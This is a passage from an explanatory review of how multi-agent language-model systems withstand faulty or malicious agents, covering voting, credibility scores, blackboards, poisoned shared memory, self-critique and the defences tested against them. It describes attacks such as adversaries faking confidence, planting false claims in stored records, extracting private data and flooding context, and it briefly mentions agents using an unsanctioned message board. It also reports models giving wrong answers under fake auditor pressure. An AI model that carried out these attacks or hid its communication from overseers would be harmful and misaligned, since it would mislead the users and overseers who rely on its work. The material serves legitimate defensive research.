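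The result shows that a system can pick one good answer over six bad ones if it has a reliable way to recognise the good one. It does not show that a majority vote can withstand six attackers. In the star with a malicious centre, five of the seven agents still had the wrong answer at the end, and the trial counted as a success because the aggregator chose the correct answer.

### Lying about confidence

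Lee and colleagues tested the confidence-based method against adversaries that gave wrong answers and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. On one set of competition maths problems, four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol faced three adversaries and answered every question correctly. The confidence-based method was right on 10% of the questions, although a majority vote would have been right every time, by four to three. On another set, the method got every question wrong with one adversary among seven agents, two of which were honest but weak.

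Confidence estimates based on internal activity are harder to fake, but they require access to the internals of each agent's model, which an outside provider is unlikely to give.

In the protocol that Lee and colleagues propose, agents score each other's answers instead of relying on stated confidence. Before each revision, an agent discards up to F answers that it scored lower than its own, where F is the largest number of faulty neighbours that the designers expect. On the competition problems with three adversaries, the final majority was right 93.3% of the time, far better than with the confidence-based method but slightly worse than a simple count would have been.

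The agents also need enough connections for information to spread after they discard these answers. Formally, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. These connections can't help an agent that scores answers badly. If it is overconfident, it may discard its neighbours' correct answers and keep its own wrong one.

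### Weighting agents by their record

A record of past performance is harder to falsify than a claim about confidence. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, gave every agent a starting score, for example 0.5, and updated it after each question:

new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

The reward runs from −1 for a bad group answer to 1 for a good one. The contribution measures how much the agent influenced that answer, and η sets how quickly scores change. If η is 0.5 and the group answer is completely wrong, an agent with a contribution of 0.4 sees its score drop from 0.5 to 0.4.

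In the main tests, three of the five agents were adversaries. When agents running Qwen 2.5 could read some of each other's messages, credibility scores raised accuracy on school maths problems to 75.5%, from 65% with an aggregator agent that did not see the scores. In the arrangement closest to crowdsourcing, where agents running Llama 3.2 answered separately, the scores added only 2 to 6 percentage points on three sets of questions.

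A plain majority vote beat credibility scoring on the school maths problems, even though most of the agents were adversaries. The vote could succeed because some adversaries switched to the correct answer during the discussion. Here too, agents told to mislead did not always behave like the ideal attackers assumed in the arithmetic.

The scores also depend on the model that awards them. In most of these tests, GPT-4o mini judged the answers and the agents' contributions. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced it with the small Llama 3.2 model, accuracy for the Qwen agents on the maths problems fell by 54%. They acknowledge that if the judge must be much stronger than the agents, giving it the task directly might work better. An attacker can also have an agent build up a good record before it starts giving false answers, as the earlier experiment with trust scores showed.

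### When the aggregator is the faulty agent

All of these calculations assume an honest aggregator, but a faulty one can ignore every vote. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Train Locally, Learn Together*, tested a team in which three agents analysed a user's request and a fourth, the synthesiser, wrote the reply. All four ran Qwen3 8B. To compromise the synthesiser, the researchers replaced its model with a version that no longer tended to refuse harmful requests. They didn't instruct it to attack anyone, and the harmful requests came from users.

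The table shows how often each set of harmful requests succeeded.

| Set of harmful requests | One ordinary agent | Team, none compromised | Team, synthesiser compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 16.98% | 19.50% | 52.83% |
| OR-Bench | 21.35% | 27.15% | 63.50% |
| StrongReject | 59.11% | 86.58% | 88.18% |
| JailbreakBench | 44.00% | 89.00% | 89.00% |

On the first two sets, compromising the synthesiser more than doubled the success rate. The compromised synthesiser still complied less often than the same altered model working alone, which complied with 72.96% of the HarmBench requests, so the three analyses may have restrained it a little. On the other two sets, compromising it made almost no difference because the team was already complying with nearly nine requests in ten. On those sets, the team of three analysts and a synthesiser was considerably less safe than a single agent.

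Chen and colleagues reduced the HarmBench figure for the compromised team from 52.83% to 26.42% by training the agents together to refuse harmful requests. Training them separately reduced it only to 34.59%. The team's refusal rate for harmless requests also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%. The defenders did not need to know which agent was compromised, but they had to be able to retrain all of them, including that one. Retraining would repair a badly trained synthesiser but would not stop an outsider who controlled it.

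### Attacking an honest aggregator

An attacker who can't replace the aggregator may still be able to fool it. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, studied systems in which a manager gives each part of a job to a group of ten agents and combines their separate answers. In one group, they made two of the ten agents malicious.

They first refine the attack on a copy of the system. One model drafts the malicious answers, a simulated manager combines them with honest ones, and a critic model explains why the attempt succeeded or failed. The drafting model then tries again, for up to 15 rounds. Some drafts contain orders for the manager, while others hide the false claim in plausible reasoning.

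When the attacker knew the honest answers, the manager's model and how the manager combined answers, the attack succeeded in up to 100% of tasks. It often worked without any of this knowledge. On news tasks where the manager summarised the answers, the attack produced a wrong result 61% of the time, and the specific wrong result the attacker wanted 49% of the time. Two agents out of ten would rarely win a vote, but what they write can still influence a manager that has to read and summarise it. Managers that chose the most confident answer, or had several other models score the answers, were also vulnerable.

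Wang and colleagues propose a defence called SecMAS, which adapts majority voting to free-text answers. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how similar every pair of answers is. If there are m agents and at most f are malicious, each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the m − f − 2 answers most like it. The manager returns the highest-scoring answer unchanged.

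With ten agents, at most two of them malicious, the rule scores each answer by its similarity to the six closest others and ignores the remaining three. At least one of those three must come from an honest agent, so an honest answer's six closest matches are all at least as similar to it as some other honest answer is. This sets a minimum for its score. Attack success fell to nearly zero, even when the attacker knew the rule and rehearsed against it.

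The mathematical guarantee requires an honest majority whose answers are close in meaning to the truth. If most of the honest agents share a misconception, SecMAS will select it. Counting votes is safer when the answer is a single number, because SecMAS may also miss small but important differences. For example, two long reports that differ only in whether the company owes $2,400 or $2,640 could score as almost identical on a measure of overall meaning.

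### When a vote approves nearly everything

A vote can also amplify the agents' own leanings. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, had four agents with different roles, such as regulator and risk manager, separately assess fictional credit applications. A fifth agent, the judge, made the final decision. When all of them ran a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the system approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those from people with low credit scores. By some measures it looked very fair, because it approved almost everyone in every demographic group.

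Bajaj and colleagues attribute this to the judge, which tended to approve an application whenever the four agents disagreed. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters did better, approving 75% of applicants with low credit scores and 90% of those with high scores. Separate assessments also avoided a problem that arose when the same agents worked in a chain, where the approval rate depended on which agent went first. The objection is therefore strongest when the judge is weak, and it does not apply to every form of crowdsourcing.

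Replacing the judge with a majority vote would not entirely remove the problem. By the jury theorem, when independent voters are each wrong more often than right, their majority is wrong even more often. For example, if seven independent agents each approved 70% of bad applications, a majority of them would approve 87%.

Requiring more than a majority can help when a wrong approval is worse than a wrong refusal. If approval takes six votes out of seven, the same agents would approve 33% of the bad applications. If each agent approved 95% of good applications, the group would approve 96% of them. But a higher threshold also makes obstruction easier. If one of the seven agents were malicious and always voted no, the group would approve only 74% of good applications, and if approval had to be unanimous, that agent could block every application.

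## How a blackboard system works and how it has been attacked

In crowdsourcing, agents work separately until they have all answered. On a blackboard, agents read each other's partial work from the start, so they can catch an error before it reaches the final answer, but they can also build on the error.

### The original blackboard

The blackboard design comes from Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1970s. It answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. It had a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and interpreted 90% of test sentences correctly.

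*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes three main parts: knowledge sources, a blackboard and a scheduler. The knowledge sources were independent programs, each with a starting condition and an action. For example, one program turned segments of sound into possible syllables, and another looked up words that contained those syllables. The programs wrote their results on the blackboard, a shared database, and never called each other. A new entry could meet another program's starting condition. The scheduler estimated how useful each waiting action would be and ran the most promising one first.

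The builders expected the programs to make mistakes, so the blackboard could hold competing interpretations of the same sounds, such as "tell Bob rings" and "till Bob brings", until more evidence arrived. Each interpretation had a credibility rating and links to the entries that had suggested it, and a rating program ran after every change. Entries gained credibility by supporting each other and fitting the recording. These rules were meant to handle accidental errors, and a malicious program could have written several false entries that supported each other, although they would still have had to fit the recording.

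*The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) traced how early systems like this one led to a general model. Recent versions keep the three parts but replace the specialised programs with language-model agents.

### One round of LbMAS

Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, built such a version, called LbMAS. When a question arrives, one agent creates a set of experts suited to it. Five permanent agents join them: a planner, a critic, a conflict-resolver, a cleaner and a decider. The system randomly assigns each agent one of two models, Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen 2.5 72B.

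At the start of a round, the board holds the messages from earlier rounds. A control unit, which is also a language model, reads the question, the board and a short description of each agent, and chooses which agents will act. The chosen agents take turns. Each receives the contents of the board as its prompt, and the system adds its message to the board before the next agent acts. A later agent can therefore correct an earlier one within the same round, or copy its mistake. The agents have no memory of their own, so they rely on the board for a record of what has happened.

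The planner breaks a hard question into smaller tasks. The critic points out errors and makes the agents that made them reconsider. If two messages contradict each other, the conflict-resolver names the agents that wrote them, and those agents can discuss the contradiction in a private part of the board before each posts a new public message. The cleaner deletes useless or redundant messages. The decider judges whether the board contains enough to answer the question.

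The process stops when the decider gives an answer, or after four rounds. Han and Zhang also tested a second way to choose the final answer, in which every agent answers from what is on the board and the system scores each answer by its total similarity to the others:

V(a_i) = Σ_j sim(a_i, a_j), summed over every j other than i

The highest-scoring answer wins. If identical answers have a similarity of 1 and different answers 0, this is the same as choosing the most common answer. Because the agents have all read the same board, one convincing false entry could change many of their votes.

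### What LbMAS gained and what it cost

Han and Zhang tested LbMAS on six sets of questions covering general knowledge, reasoning and maths. It averaged 81.7% with the decider and almost the same with the similarity vote. The best other multi-agent system tested, a debate system called ChatEval, averaged 80.6%. A single Qwen agent that reasoned step by step averaged 80.1%, so the blackboard's advantage over a single agent was less than two percentage points.

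A majority vote did much worse, at 60.6%. But its voters seem to have answered without reasoning step by step, since single agents that answered directly averaged 54.7% and 59.9%. So the comparison is weak evidence about crowdsourcing.

On 500 competition maths problems, LbMAS used 4.7 million tokens, or about 9,400 per problem. Only one of six other multi-agent systems used fewer, and it scored 65.8%, compared with 72.6% for LbMAS. The system that used the most tokens used 16.7 million, mostly to search for a good workflow in advance. However, the single Qwen agent beat them all, with 76.4%. LbMAS overtook it only when all its agents ran Qwen, which raised its score to 78.6%.

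The control unit mainly reduced token use. When agents decided for themselves whether to contribute, accuracy barely changed, but the system used roughly three to four and a half times as many tokens.

None of these tests included a faulty or malicious agent. The critic and the conflict-resolver might catch one, but the design gives a few agents much of the power. A faulty control unit could leave the critic out of every round, a faulty cleaner could delete the correct invoice total, and a faulty decider could ignore the board. A blackboard with these roles therefore has some of the same weak points as a star, even though its agents communicate through a shared space.

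### Terrarium, a testbed for attacks

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Terrarium*, built a blackboard system to study attacks. Its boards are append-only, so agents can read and add messages but have no tool for editing or erasing them.

A system can have several boards, and a graph decides which agents share one. The graph comes from the way Terrarium scores the group's decisions. In simplified form, the score is

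F(x) = Σ_k f_k(x_{S_k})

where x is the full list of decisions and each term f_k depends only on the decisions in the set S_k. The graph connects each term to the decisions that affect it, and agents whose decisions affect the same term can share a board. Two agents arranging a meeting they will both attend need to talk, for example, while agents with no meetings in common do not. Limiting membership also keeps irrelevant messages out of an agent's context, the limited amount of text that its model can take in at once.

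The testbed has three scenarios. In one, ten agents schedule meetings around their users' preferences and travel times. In another, six personal assistants choose outfits in colours that suit their users and match, or avoid matching, what other people are wearing. In the third, eight smart-home agents schedule household tasks to keep total electricity demand within the sustainable supply. The agents discuss their plans on the boards, then act. On a scale from 0 (worst possible result) to 100 (best possible), groups running GPT-4.1 mini averaged 81.8 for meetings, 61.0 for outfits and 65.4 for household tasks.

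Nakamura and colleagues tried four attacks on the meeting scenario. Two aimed to spoil the schedule. An adversarial agent in the group, which could only interfere with its own board and misstate its own preferences, lowered the score by 0.1 points. An outside attacker that tampered with messages lowered it by 1.0 point with one intervention and 2.7 points with three. Scores varied by about 5 to 10 points between runs, and the researchers describe these reductions as not significant. They also write that one adversarial agent is enough to misalign the whole system, a much stronger claim than a drop of 0.1 points can support. The effect may have been small because a malicious agent could not make the other agents' scheduling decisions.

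The third attack targeted privacy. One agent knew private information about another and had instructions not to reveal it. The attacker asked for the information and obtained it with 100% accuracy, as judged by a language model that compared the answers with the real data. In an example from the project's web page, *Revisiting the Blackboard for Multi-Agent Safety, Privacy, and Security Studies*, an adversarial agent called Charlie asks what to consider when choosing a meeting time, and Bob's agent replies with Alice's preferred times and the building where she has a meeting.

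The fourth attack filled the agents' context with so much text that the model returned an error. It worked in all 30 runs and cost a fraction of what the scheduling task cost. The system failed completely on privacy and availability, yet it would look robust if judged only by the quality of the final schedule.

### The case for and against a shared board

As the invoice example showed, agents can correct a wrong price on the board if they check it, but they can also copy it unchecked. An objection also stays on the board for later readers to find, and if entries record their authors, the team can look for other mistakes by the same agent.

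On the other hand, agents that would otherwise have made different errors may now make the same one. Every entry also takes up some of the readers' limited context, so a large volume of poor material can crowd out good material, as it did in the fourth Terrarium attack.

A recent experiment suggests that agents are much less critical of a stored record than of a claim another agent makes in front of them.

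### Poisoned shared memory

Some systems use a longer-lived kind of blackboard that keeps records of past tasks and shows relevant ones to agents working on new tasks. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, Ahn and Chang (2026) tested what happens when one member of the team misuses this kind of blackboard.

Three agents running GPT-5.4 nano answered multiple-choice questions. Each agent answered alone, read the others' answers and revised its own, and then a majority vote decided the result. The team answered ten questions before the one the attacker was targeting. On up to three of those ten, a malicious agent helped the team find the right answer but added a false claim relevant to the target question. The system saved the discussion as a successful record and retrieved the three most relevant records before each new question.

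The table shows how often the team switched to the attacker's chosen answer, as a percentage of the questions it answered correctly without an attack. "Selective memory" is an existing system that organises past records and extracts lessons from them instead of reusing them in full.

| Condition | Reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Medicine (MedMCQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim made only in the current discussion | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
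| False claim in a stored record, attacker absent | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| False claim in a stored record, attacker present | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Same attack, selective memory | 22.2% | 34.2% | 39.5% |
| Same attack, basic memory with an auditor | 15.7% | 45.8% | 67.2% |
| Same attack, selective memory with an auditor | 7.4% | 17.7% | 27.6% |

The record did considerable damage even when the attacker took no part in the later discussion. Ahn and Chang attribute this to credibility, since agents treat a live claim as one agent's opinion but a stored record as something that has already worked for the team. In one medical case, an honest agent acknowledged the evidence for the correct answer but still followed the record.

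Timing may also have contributed, because the agents read the record before giving their first answers but saw the live claim only after answering alone. When Ahn and Chang repeated the experiment with another model, Gemma 4 31B, the honest agents who had read the record had an average confidence of 0.61 in the attacker's answer before the attacker posted anything in the discussion. When the attacker made the same claim without a stored record, their average confidence after reading it was 0.03. The majority vote offered little protection because all the voters had read the same false record.

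The basic memory saved a discussion only if the team's final answer matched the answer key, a stricter test than most real systems could apply. False claims still got into the memory because a correct final answer does not make every statement in the discussion true. Agents resisted false claims best on the reasoning questions, where they could work out the answer themselves.

The attacker had the advantage of knowing the later question beforehand. This would be unrealistic for many jobs, but an agent that processes the same supplier's invoices every month could predict a later task fairly well.

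### Append-only logs and author identity

An append-only log prevents an agent from erasing an objection or hiding what it wrote earlier. Terrarium uses such logs, but Nakamura and colleagues did not compare them with editable boards, so the logs' protective effect is untested. The logs do not prevent flooding, which succeeded every time. A false entry also stays in the log, and any correction has to be a separate entry that readers might miss.

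The closest evidence on deletion comes from LbMAS. When the cleaner marked redundant messages instead of deleting them, the system got nine fewer questions right out of 1,140 on general knowledge, one fewer out of 198 on graduate-level science and eight fewer out of 500 on maths. These differences are small, and the test didn't cover malicious messages. Permanent logs can also conflict with privacy. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, points out that an unalterable log is good for auditing but makes it impossible to delete someone's data.

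Recording who wrote each entry is part of tracking its provenance, or where it came from. How much the writer's name helps depends on how the false information arrived, and *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) distinguishes three routes. If a malicious agent writes a false entry directly, the recorded name identifies that agent. If an honest agent copies false information from a web page, the system also needs to record the page. If an agent behaves well for a long time before it starts lying, its good reputation makes the lie more believable, as the experiment with trust scores showed for group discussion.

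*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording which agent introduced a claim, which agent failed to verify it and which message passed it on. For the invoice, this would distinguish the agent that misread the price from the one that approved the payment. But even complete provenance cannot establish that a claim is true or still applies. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a genuine booking confirmation that remains traceable to its source after someone cancels the booking.

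Adding authors' names to stored records looks promising as a safeguard against poisoned memory, because agents doubted the same claim when it clearly came from one agent. However, Ahn and Chang did not test whether the names would restore that doubt.

### Write permissions and separate boards

Write permissions are better tested. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for teams in which agents have private memories and can save information to a shared store. The defence checks an item when an agent first saves it, when it moves from private to shared memory, when an agent retrieves it and when another agent is about to use it. It can keep a suspicious item in storage without making it available to any agent.

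The checks use fixed rules rather than another language model. They add up eight weighted warning signs, and 44% of the weight is on signs about where the item came from and how it has spread. Other signs include instructions to prefer a particular answer and unsupported claims that someone has verified the item. An item also becomes less trusted when tasks that use it fail.

In the main experiments, three of eight agents were attackers. One test, in which agents chose actions in simulated apps, compared the full set of checks with a filter that used the same information but acted only at retrieval. Agents completed 65.0% of tasks successfully with the filter and 88.4% with the full set. The share of honest agents' final answers that were wrong after retrieving poisoned memory was 21.6% with the filter and 0.1% with the full set. In a separate test on long conversation histories, removing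 the check between private and shared memory did the most harm, reducing task success from 73.6% to 60.0%. This supports the view that entry to the shared store is an important point to control.

These results depend on favourable conditions. The defence assumes that provenance records are accurate, and it used the benchmark's answer key, which a company paying real invoices would not have, to learn which tasks had succeeded. Without that feedback, success in the simulated apps fell from 88.4% to 67.7%, only slightly above the retrieval filter, which still had the feedback.

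The defence also worked poorly in some settings. In one test of attacks through tools, teams running Gemma completed only 33.3% of tasks with the defence, compared with 60.5% with PIGuard, a detector that screens retrieved text for hidden instructions. Xiong and colleagues combined the two defences in two settings, and in both the success rate was higher than with either one alone. With 50 agents, the full checks reduced the share of damaged answers only from 24.3% to 21.8%.

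Separate boards limit who can read entries as well as who can write them. Splitting ten agents into two boards of five cuts the number of other agents that can directly read a false entry from nine to four. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* suggests that dividing memory and privileges may be a longer-lasting defence than filtering prompts alone. Terrarium can divide agents this way, but Nakamura and colleagues did not compare one large board with several small ones under attack. Their privacy test points to a weakness, since an agent with access to two boards can repeat on one what it read on the other. Separation also fails if agents find another channel, such as the unsanctioned message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026.

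### Critics, cleaners and auditors

LbMAS has a critic and a cleaner, but Han and Zhang did not test either against sabotage or measure how much the critic contributed to accuracy without sabotage. As with reflexion, a critic that reads only the board cannot tell whether the entries on it match the invoice.

The auditor in Ahn and Chang's experiment is the closest thing to a tested critic. It reviewed the team's records afterwards and flagged suspicious behaviour. Ahn and Chang counted an attack as blocked if the auditor flagged the final discussion or any of the three earlier ones the attacker had chosen, which assumes someone would have acted on the warning in time. Even so, with basic memory, the team still gave the attacker's answer to two-thirds of the medical questions. The auditor did much better on reasoning questions, where a false claim could visibly contradict the working. Medical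 claims were hard to judge from the transcript alone. An auditor with access to reliable medical references might do better, but the experiment did not include one.

Selective memory reduced the damage differently, by showing agents less of the past rather than by detecting attacks. With basic memory, at least one poisoned record reached the later question in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the question set. With selective memory, this fell to between 51% and 58%. Because agents see fewer records, selective memory could also leave out a useful one.

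### Rollback

If a false entry gets through, the team needs to undo its effects. Deleting the wrong desk price from the board is not enough if another agent has already used it to calculate a total and a third has written a payment order.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) proposes using provenance to trace which memories and steps depended on a faulty entry, then deleting or isolating the affected memories and repeating the affected steps. The procedure isolates an unsupported memory derived from the faulty entry only if the memory still contains a specific detail, such as a number or date, that appears in the faulty entry but not in reliable ones. This avoids discarding good work, but it could miss a $2,640 total based on the $370 price if the memory containing the total no longer mentions that price. Correcting the total would then require repeating the calculation.

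Such procedures are still rare. Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works in their June 2026 survey. None reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required, and nearly all the work on keeping records consistent during recovery concerned single agents. In a team, several agents may have used the false entry before anyone notices it, and some may have added correct work worth keeping.

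Rollback can also cause problems outside the board. An agent restored to an earlier state may have no record of a payment it has already sent, and could send it again. Ding and colleagues describe this as a possible attack, since someone who can trigger a restoration may be able to make an agent repeat an irreversible action or reuse a permission it has already used up. To prevent this, the system must keep a record of completed outside actions that rollback does not erase.

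## When self-critique catches a fault and when it does not

In reflexion, a critic reviews an answer while it is still a draft, whereas rollback limits the damage after agents have used a false entry. Reflexion's success depends on how well the critic tells right answers from wrong ones and on which agent writes the revision.

### The original Reflexion method

The reflexion pattern is named after the method in *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). Teaching a model from its mistakes usually meant training it further, which takes many examples and a lot of computing power. Reflexion instead gives the model written notes about its earlier attempts, without changing the model itself.

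An actor attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt, often only as a pass or a fail. A language model then reads the attempt, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. The system keeps the latest one to three reflections in memory, and the actor reads them before its next attempt. The cycle ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the system reaches its limit.

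In one text-based household task, an agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up a mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then went to desk 2 and tried to use the lamp there. In its reflection, the agent noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first. Its second attempt succeeded. Over 12 rounds of attempts, the agent completed 130 of 134 such tasks, 22 percentage points more than the same agent without reflections. The evaluator was a simple rule that flagged an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 steps.

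Reflexion did not help in every test. In a simulated online shop, the researchers stopped after four rounds because the agent was not improving. StarChat, a weaker model, solved 26% of a set of programming problems with or without Reflexion.

For programming, GPT-4 wrote up to six tests of its own program, and a computer ran them. The table shows the results on two sets of problems, each in two programming languages, and how often the tests misjudged a program.

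| Problems | Solved without Reflexion | Solved with Reflexion | Share of passing programs that were wrong | Share of failing programs that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80% | 91% | 1% | 40% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60% | 68% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Rust | 71% | 75% | 16% | 51% |
| MBPP, Python | 80% | 77% | 16% | 59% |

Shinn and colleagues also removed parts of the method on the 50 hard Rust problems. With the tests but no written reflection, the score stayed at 60%. With reflection but no tests, it fell to 52%, because the agent couldn't tell when a program was already right and kept editing it. Eight percentage points is only four problems, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

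### A formula for the critic

Suppose an actor gets a share e of its answers wrong. A critic flags a share d of the wrong answers and a share a of the right ones, and the actor revises everything the critic flags. If each revision is right with probability r, the final accuracy is

(1 − e)(1 − a) + [(1 − e)a + ed]r

The first term covers right answers that the critic leaves alone. The square brackets contain all the flagged answers, both right and wrong.

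In a hypothetical example, an agent gets 30 of every 100 invoice totals wrong. Its critic flags 60% of the wrong totals and 10% of the right ones, and 70% of revisions are right. The critic therefore flags 25 totals, 18 wrong and 7 right, and leaves the other 63 right totals alone. Revising the 25 gives 17.5 right totals on average, so accuracy rises from 70% to 80.5%. The table keeps the error rate e at 0.3 and the share of revisions that are right, r, at 0.7, and changes only the critic.

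| Critic | Wrong answers flagged (d) | Right answers flagged (a) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.700 |
| Useful | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.805 |
| Shares the actor's blind spots | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.721 |
| Flags everything | 1 | 1 | 0.700 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 0.910 |
| Hostile | 0 | 1 | 0.490 |

A hostile critic sends back every right answer and approves every wrong one. It could do more damage by suggesting a false correction, which would also lower r.

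Self-critique raises accuracy only if flagged answers are right more often after revision than before. If 7 of the 25 invoice totals a critic flags (28%) were already right, revisions that are right 70% of the time raise accuracy. But with a better actor that got only 5% of invoices wrong, 76% of the totals flagged by the same critic would already be right, and the same revisions would lower overall accuracy from 95% to about 94%.

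This condition helps explain the Reflexion results for Python. On MBPP, 59% of the programs that failed the agent's tests were correct, compared with 40% on HumanEval, so revisions had to succeed more often to be worth making. The MBPP score ended three points below its starting point, so unless that difference was chance, the revisions must have broken some correct programs. Shinn and colleagues attribute the poor MBPP result to wrong programs that passed the tests, but missing an error only leaves a wrong answer in place and can't lower the score.

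The formula is simplified in that it uses the same r for every revision. An actor may be better at keeping a right answer than at repairing a wrong one, or the reverse if it tends to change its answers when criticized.

### Who criticises, and who can stop the answer

An agent that criticises its own draft uses the same model that wrote it and usually the same information. If it read the desk price as $370 the first time, it may well do so again, which makes d small. A separate critic can run a different model, work from a fresh copy of the invoice or use a calculator. It can also keep working as intended when hidden instructions in a file have taken over the actor.

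A separate critic model can still miss a fault, since different models often make the same mistakes. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025) describes critics that sometimes argued from their own mistaken understanding even after receiving the correct answer. The remedy was to make the critic restate the correct answer and judge the draft against it before explaining anything.

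If the actor is malicious and also writes the revision, r is zero and criticism alone does not fix the fault. The critic could flag every false total and receive a new false total each time. Either another agent has to write the revision or the critic's objection has to stop the payment.

Many reviewers cannot stop the work they review. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work still goes ahead, from a gate, which changes what the system can do next. Jarmak also recommends treating a corrected program as a new candidate that needs its own check, so that an earlier verdict is not applied to it.

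In the invoice example, suppose the useful critic can block payments and sends every flagged invoice to a person. The company would automatically pay 63 right totals and 12 wrong ones, and the person would handle the other 25. Under revision without a second check, it would pay all 100, and about 20 would be wrong. Blocking prevents more bad payments but creates more work for people. It also gives a hostile critic more power, since that critic could hold back all 70 right totals and let the 30 wrong ones through.

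### Self-correction without outside feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a model answer a question, review its answer for problems without help, and answer again, for up to two rounds. In a second version, they used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

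| Model and questions | First answer | After two rounds of self-review | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Self-review lowered accuracy in every row, and the answer key raised it. The key is equivalent to a perfect critic, with d = 1 and a = 0, so using it cannot lower accuracy. Huang and colleagues point out that earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on such a key. One was Reflexion's experiment on factual questions, in which the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one. The objection doesn't apply to Reflexion's programming results, because the agent wrote its own tests. Running them still supplied information that rereading the program would not.

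The wording of the request explains part of the loss in accuracy. Asking a model to find problems with its answer suggests that there are some, and on common-sense questions GPT-3.5 could usually find another option that looked plausible. A more neutral request, which allowed that the answer might be right, still lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on school maths from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round. None of the three wordings tested on that model raised its accuracy above that of its first answers.

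Huang and colleagues found two other ways in which a test can make criticism look more effective than it is. One is to ignore how many answers each method generates. Three agents that debated maths problems for two rounds produced nine answers per problem and reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

Self-critique can appear to work because the critic has better instructions than the actor. In an earlier experiment, a model had to write text using a list of 20 to 30 concepts, and revision raised the share of concepts it included from 44% to 67%. However, the first prompt had not clearly required all of them. When Huang and colleagues made that requirement clear, the first drafts included 81.8%, and revision lowered the figure to 75.1%.

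### Training models to take criticism

These results come from models now several generations old, but the problem persisted in 2026. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) challenged models' answers to science questions and counted how many changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. On biology questions, the accuracy of Qwen3-max, a large model from Alibaba, fell from 51.2% to 48.8% after the challenge because it lost more right answers than it gained.

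The challenges contained no scientific information. Each one opposed the answer, asked for a check or expressed agreement. The experiment therefore tested whether a model could re-examine its own reasoning under social pressure, not whether it could use a specific objection. In two earlier studies cited by Xu and colleagues, models often failed to improve their answers even when given strong outside feedback.

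They then trained two smaller models to respond better to challenges. A model earned 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and lost 1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. It earned 0.6 for keeping a right answer and lost 0.1 for staying wrong. The tone of the challenge varied at random, so a model could not earn points simply by changing its answer whenever someone objected.

Across three sets of questions, average accuracy after the challenge rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 45.4% to 55.6% for one with 9 billion. Rewarding only the final answer did little to improve how the models responded to criticism. A separately trained model tidied up the final answers before scoring, so these figures describe the whole system, not the retrained model alone.

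Other researchers have trained the critic instead. *Critique-RL* (2025) shows why that is difficult. Some of its critics were too cautious and encouraged the actor to keep its answers. More aggressive critics got more errors corrected but also put more right answers at risk, raising both d and a in the formula.

*RefCritic* (2025) rewarded a critic both for judging answers correctly and for giving advice that improved the next attempt. This consistently improved results on difficult maths problems, whereas training the critic only to imitate examples of criticism was not enough. A program can check maths answers during training, but a company would find it harder to score advice on a contract or a hiring decision.

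### Reviewers who agree on a wrong answer

A false objection can do more damage when it seems to come from several reviewers. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave models a task and told them that other AI models, acting as auditors, had agreed on an answer, which was always wrong. The auditors existed only in the prompt, so they could not reply.

Without auditors, GPT-5.4 got every task right in two of the three test sets and 98% right in the third. When the prompt named two auditors, its accuracy fell to 43% on general assistant tasks, 23% on software tasks and 9% on tasks based on long conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy also fell, to 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy stayed steady in all three sets, even when the prompt named five auditors.

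GPT-5.4 often worked out the right answer and then gave a wrong one, and better reasoning would not fix those failures. In one condition, its reasoning was valid in 68% of cases, but 23% of its final answers were right. In other cases, it neither adopted the auditors' answer nor completed the task properly.

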